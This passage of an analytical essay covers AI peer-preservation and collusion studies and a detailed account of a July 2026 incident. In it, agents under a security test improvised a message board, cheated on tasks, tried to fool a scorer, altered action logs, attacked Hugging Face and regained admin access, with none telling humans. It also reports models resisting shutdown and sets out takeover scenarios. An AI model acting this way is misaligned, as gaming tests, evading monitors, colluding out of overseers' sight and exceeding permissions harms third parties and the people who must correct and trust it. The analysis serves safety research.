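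Training data is one possible source of both tendencies. The replication tested OLMo-3-7B at three stages of its later training and added up its rates for the four kinds of behaviour. The totals were 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points, so the tendency was already there at the first stage tested and hardly changed in size. Saving the weights became rarer, however, and behaving differently when unmonitored became more common. This evidence comes from only one small model, which the researchers couldn't test before the first of these stages because it couldn't yet use the necessary tools.

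Task incentives explain more of the collusion than of the peer-preservation. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were much less willing to accept secret hints when the instruction to win was removed. Incentives can also make a model resist its own shutdown when no peer is involved. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models with unfinished tasks interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind suggested in March 2026 that prompts stressing a goal had caused earlier findings of self-preservation. But saving a peer rarely helps a model finish its task and often means doing the task badly. The default prompt in the peer experiments urges the model to keep working and says that it needs no permission, which might encourage bold actions of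 all kinds, so the later paper includes a version without that passage.

Strategy is the explanation closest to the game theory, but these experiments support it least. A strategic model would protect a peer because it expected something in return, such as protection later. The researchers chose economic games for the shared history partly so that the peer would seem irrelevant to the present task and to future ones. The results on capability don't clearly support strategy either. In the replication, larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers less than smaller ones did. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash save its peer's weights more often, but it had the opposite effect on GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

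A more direct test would tell some models that the peer will grade them next week and others that they will never deal with it again. If the first group protected the peer much more often, expecting favours in return would be part of the cause. Offering the models a reward for reporting the peer would then show how much they would give up to protect it.

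## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In the experiments on language models, researchers set up the situations in which models could cooperate. But in July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale even though their developer, OpenAI, had meant to keep them apart. During a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and use security flaws, agents broke out of their isolation, tried to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

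The most detailed account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

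OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and a limited budget. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had improvised, and by 13 July they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers ran on a single internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

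### What the agents had in common

Each task asked an agent to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The board started with one agent's request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, and an agent whose task was solvable confirmed that the method worked. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check. Most of the agents that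 attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer. This work gained them nothing because OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check.

The agents therefore wanted a way of cheating that the scorer would accept. Any number of agents can use such a method, and one agent's pass takes nothing away from another's, so they had no reason to exclude anyone. This made cooperation much easier than in the coalition games, where the members had to divide a fixed prize and a smaller group could sometimes do better by leaving. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise themselves when their interests coincide, but it provides little evidence about whether they could agree on how to share something scarce.

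### How they organised the work

The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. Wijk and colleagues call the second agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] decided it should delegate and "not own everything", and then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

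Those agents often passed parts of their work to other agents. The group had leaders but didn't depend on any one of them for orders. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. But that agent sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face.

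The agents also developed rules for shared resources that only one of them could safely use or change at a time. Each resource had an "owner". An agent could post HOLD to ask the others to wait, or VETO to stop a plan. Once, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner wasn't answering. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

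The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint about an agent that kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. These conflicts fit the theory fairly well. The agents shared information freely, since they lost little by doing so, but got in each other's way when they needed the same resource.

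Some conventions caught on only at the second attempt. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a different agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. The main message board had also overtaken one that was five hours older. A mailbox or message board is useful only if others use it too, so choosing one is a coordination game with more than one equilibrium, and being first doesn't guarantee adoption.

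On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had posted under another agent's name by mistake and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows that a message comes from whoever first claimed the name, but not that the sender will keep a promise. Programs in a program equilibrium can check whether others will keep their promises by reading each other's code. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

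It is hard to say how much this organisation achieved. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the investigators at first didn't know whether the holds and vetoes had any effect or were a kind of play-acting. They were convinced that the effect was real only after they had traced whole projects from one agent to the next. The agents did reach some milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have. But by 13 July they had not found a general way past the check they imagined, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals.

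### Free-riding and sacrifice

When a method works for everyone, each agent has a reason to let the others do the research. An agent could have worked only on its own task, or urged others to take on the general problems, and then used whatever they found. Wijk and colleagues looked for this free-riding and noticed none. Agents preferred work that would help with their own task, and a small fraction stayed with that task throughout, but most shared their findings without asking for anything in return. Explicit trades, such as an offer to run a useful process for another agent if it did the same, were rare.

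Some agents even ran experiments that could end their own chances of success. A few of these could reveal something about the scorer only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so that agent could never use the result.

Let p be an agent's chance of passing if it carries on with its own task, N the number of other agents that could use the result, e the amount by which the result would raise each one's chance, and w the weight the agent gives to another agent's success compared with its own. If the experiment is certain to end the agent's own chances, it is worthwhile when

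wNe > p.

Suppose the result would raise 200 agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing would then volunteer only if w were above 0.25, while an agent with a 2 percent chance would volunteer if w were above 0.01.

Many volunteers were closer to the second kind. Agents that had illegitimately seen the answer to their task believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did next, and called themselves "poisoned". PHASEONE[big] also told some agents to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. The agent EARLY[big] still had a very large budget but thought it was poisoned. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

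Other agents hesitated. KAM1196A had promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent replied that the result would save hundreds and asked it to keep its promise. In its reasoning, KAM1196A said it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but felt that fairness required it to go ahead. It seems to have agreed, though the investigators aren't sure that it ran the experiment. In an earlier case, an agent agreed to a test that might crash it and never reported back. Within ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

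These sacrifices are weaker evidence of altruism than they appear, because agents with almost no chance of passing had little to give up. The agents may also have been obeying rather than weighing costs and benefits. KAM1196A had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective." But a purely selfish agent would have had no reason to volunteer.

Agent 49903, which first proposed these experiments, was about to run a more ambitious version but withdrew after estimating that the risk to its own run was more than 10 percent and that the new method would matter in less than 5 percent of cases. If it had valued other agents' success as much as its own, even a small chance of helping hundreds of them would probably have been worth the risk. Cotra thinks the agents were altruistic enough to accept a loss for a large benefit to the others, but not for a small one.

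Near the end of their runs, several agents passed on what they knew or ran experiments for the others. This is harder to reconcile with the theory of repeated games, which predicts that selfish players will defect in the last round.

### Why none of them told people

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, but none of them went through with it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others saw no way to reach anyone, although agents on the board had internet access by then and could have sent an email. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

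Most of the agents understood what they were doing. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One agent noted both points but carried on, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". After one agent showed that a first break-in worked, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

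The investigators describe one agent that declined to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. OpenAI reports that several walked away and that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but it doesn't say how many. Their refusal didn't stop the attack, and none of these agents is known to have told a person about it.

Messages from other agents could weaken an agent's scruples or reinforce them. One agent had stopped because it thought a step would do unauthorised harm, but it continued when another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. While the group was breaking into a company's servers, an agent proposed sending a polite email to a researcher to ask for access to some data. It asked the board for consent, a second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

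The earlier models of informers don't predict much here, because nobody had offered these agents a reward for reporting, but their silence is still evidence about safety in numbers. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 0.25 percent chance of telling someone, there would have been a 95 percent chance that at least one did. Either the chance was lower or the agents weren't independent. Most of them ran on the same model and faced similar tasks, so their silence may be closer to a single decision repeated 1,200 times.

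### Whether this was a bid for freedom of action

The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
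| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications closely, so small differences mean little. But it is clear that nearly all the agents wanted to pass the test and far fewer mentioned helping others.

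Many also wanted things with no specific use in mind. Two-thirds were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and almost half were simply exploring. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra summed up this attitude as "we should increase our capabilities, our knowledge, our freedom of action". The instrumental convergence argument predicts this, and Kreps's account of flexibility helps explain it. The agents didn't know how the scorer worked, so they couldn't know which tools they would need. General access was valuable because it would help in many cases.

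The agents therefore sought freedom of action to pass the test. There is much less evidence that they sought autonomy. An agent that wanted lasting independence from people would try to keep running and to avoid the attention of anyone who could stop it. These agents put their own runs at risk and rarely considered people. They tried to get past automated security checks and occasionally gave a malicious change an innocent description, but they mostly tried to hide what they were doing from the scorer.

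They also remained easy to stop. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

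OpenAI found it harder to remove what the agents had built than to remove the agents themselves. Its models had already used an improvised message board during training in May and June. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system for security reasons, which erased the board, though the people leading the response hadn't understood its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI noticed the activity that day and began to shut the tests down. This resembles entrenchment, but there is no sign that the earlier agents planned it.

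### Why they cooperated

A shared goal explains much of the cooperation. Most of the agents on the board had tasks they couldn't solve, and a single method of cheating would have helped all of them. But a shared goal doesn't explain why agents kept helping when they were about to stop, or why some with solvable tasks joined in.

The agents' similarity may have made cooperation easier. They often understood very short messages at once, which Wijk and colleagues suggest is because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, compared them to a single person, in that if one decides to join a conspiracy, the others probably will too. This resembles the argument that copies can treat their own choices as evidence of what the others will do. But in the reasoning that the investigators quote, the agents appeal to fairness, to peers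 and to the size of the benefit, and never argue that if one cooperates, the others will too. Similarity may have led them to the same decision without any of them reasoning about their similarity. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined as well, so the agents didn't have to be exact copies, though both models came from the same developer.

OpenAI puts more weight on training. It had trained its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents without that tool had improvised other channels, and training had then reinforced the behaviour. It also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one training run that contributed to the research model. This would explain why agents used the board and took assignments from strangers so readily. Wijk and colleagues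 add that agents may have taken those assignments to be instructions.

Training probably explains why the agents were ready to cooperate, and the impossible tasks gave them something to cooperate on. OpenAI had taught them to work together and had accidentally rewarded some of them for doing so without permission, so the incident was less spontaneous than it looked to some observers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw in it "a culture of emergent cooperation among AI systems", as quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. The agents did invent many of their rules and roles during those few days.

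Peer-preservation seems to explain at most a small part of what happened. In the peer-preservation experiments, models acted to save another model from shutdown, whereas these agents pressed each other to take risks that could end their runs. They were loyal, if that is the right word, to the group and its projects more than to any one member.

Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other by experiment. OpenAI restricted access to the research model after the incident, so outside researchers can't run it. Useful tests would give similar agents solvable tasks, use models not trained in teamwork, or mix models from several developers. It would be much more worrying if cooperation continued under all three changes than if it disappeared after one.

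### How far the evidence reaches

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, and their understanding of the attack changed a great deal. After the second visit, they learned that their transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the messages about the attack. OpenAI then gave them a larger set. They looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages and found a likely author for 99, so the figures for scale are fairly reliable.

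The descriptions of the agents' motives are less reliable. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. Sol made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. It may also have made their deceptions look more innocent. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that Sol misled them on purpose, though they saw no sign of this.

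OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation would cover. Nearly all the evidence comes from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the training in which the behaviour developed and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The company could remove confidential details, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote word for word.

The two accounts seem to conflict over whether agents succeeded in altering the records of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which an agent had made the record show something other than the command it ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received. The alterations the investigators found were small,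 obvious tests, and the agents did not alter their written reasoning. But more skilful alterations would have been harder to find.

### How close this came to a takeover

Cotra's personal assessment after the investigation went well beyond the joint report. Platformer reports that she felt the incident had gone more than halfway towards a complete AI takeover. She expected that within about six months, AI agents would probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. These agents might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control over how it develops later systems.

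On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra compared the incident with earlier cases of cheating. A year before, a typical case involved one agent taking a shortcut that needed only minutes. The OpenAI agents pursued projects for days, sought abilities that might be useful later, and accepted losses to benefit each other.

OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot, but its technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In a test after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The company says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

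This is good evidence that the behaviour depends on the setting, and that developers can make it much rarer. It is less reassuring about takeover, because OpenAI hadn't applied those protections to the test. Developers often study their most capable models with fewer safeguards than their products have, and a takeover from inside an AI company would start with models like those. Cotra also doubts that the hacking test caused the behaviour. OpenAI had described another agent that broke out of its restrictions while working on a biology task that required a tool it didn't have.

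Patel's view of what happened after 13 July falls between the two. In the passage that Platformer quotes, he says the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a lasting hidden presence at OpenAI, or even having copied themselves out. He doubts that they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now.

Whether the incident went more than halfway to a takeover depends on the measure. The agents showed that hundreds of AI systems can divide up work, enforce some rules and accept individual losses. But a takeover needs several things at once, and progress on cooperation doesn't make up for lacking the others. These agents were trying to pass a test, made little effort to hide from people, and never had to divide anything as valuable as control over the future.

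Cotra agrees that the agents' indifference to people was one of the most comforting things about the incident, but she thinks it could easily have been different. The agents planned around an automated scorer because the published description of the test mentioned one. She thinks that if the description had said that people review the transcripts, the agents would probably have worked just as hard to deceive those people. Researchers could test this in a secure setting by changing that one detail and counting how many agents plan to fool the reviewers.
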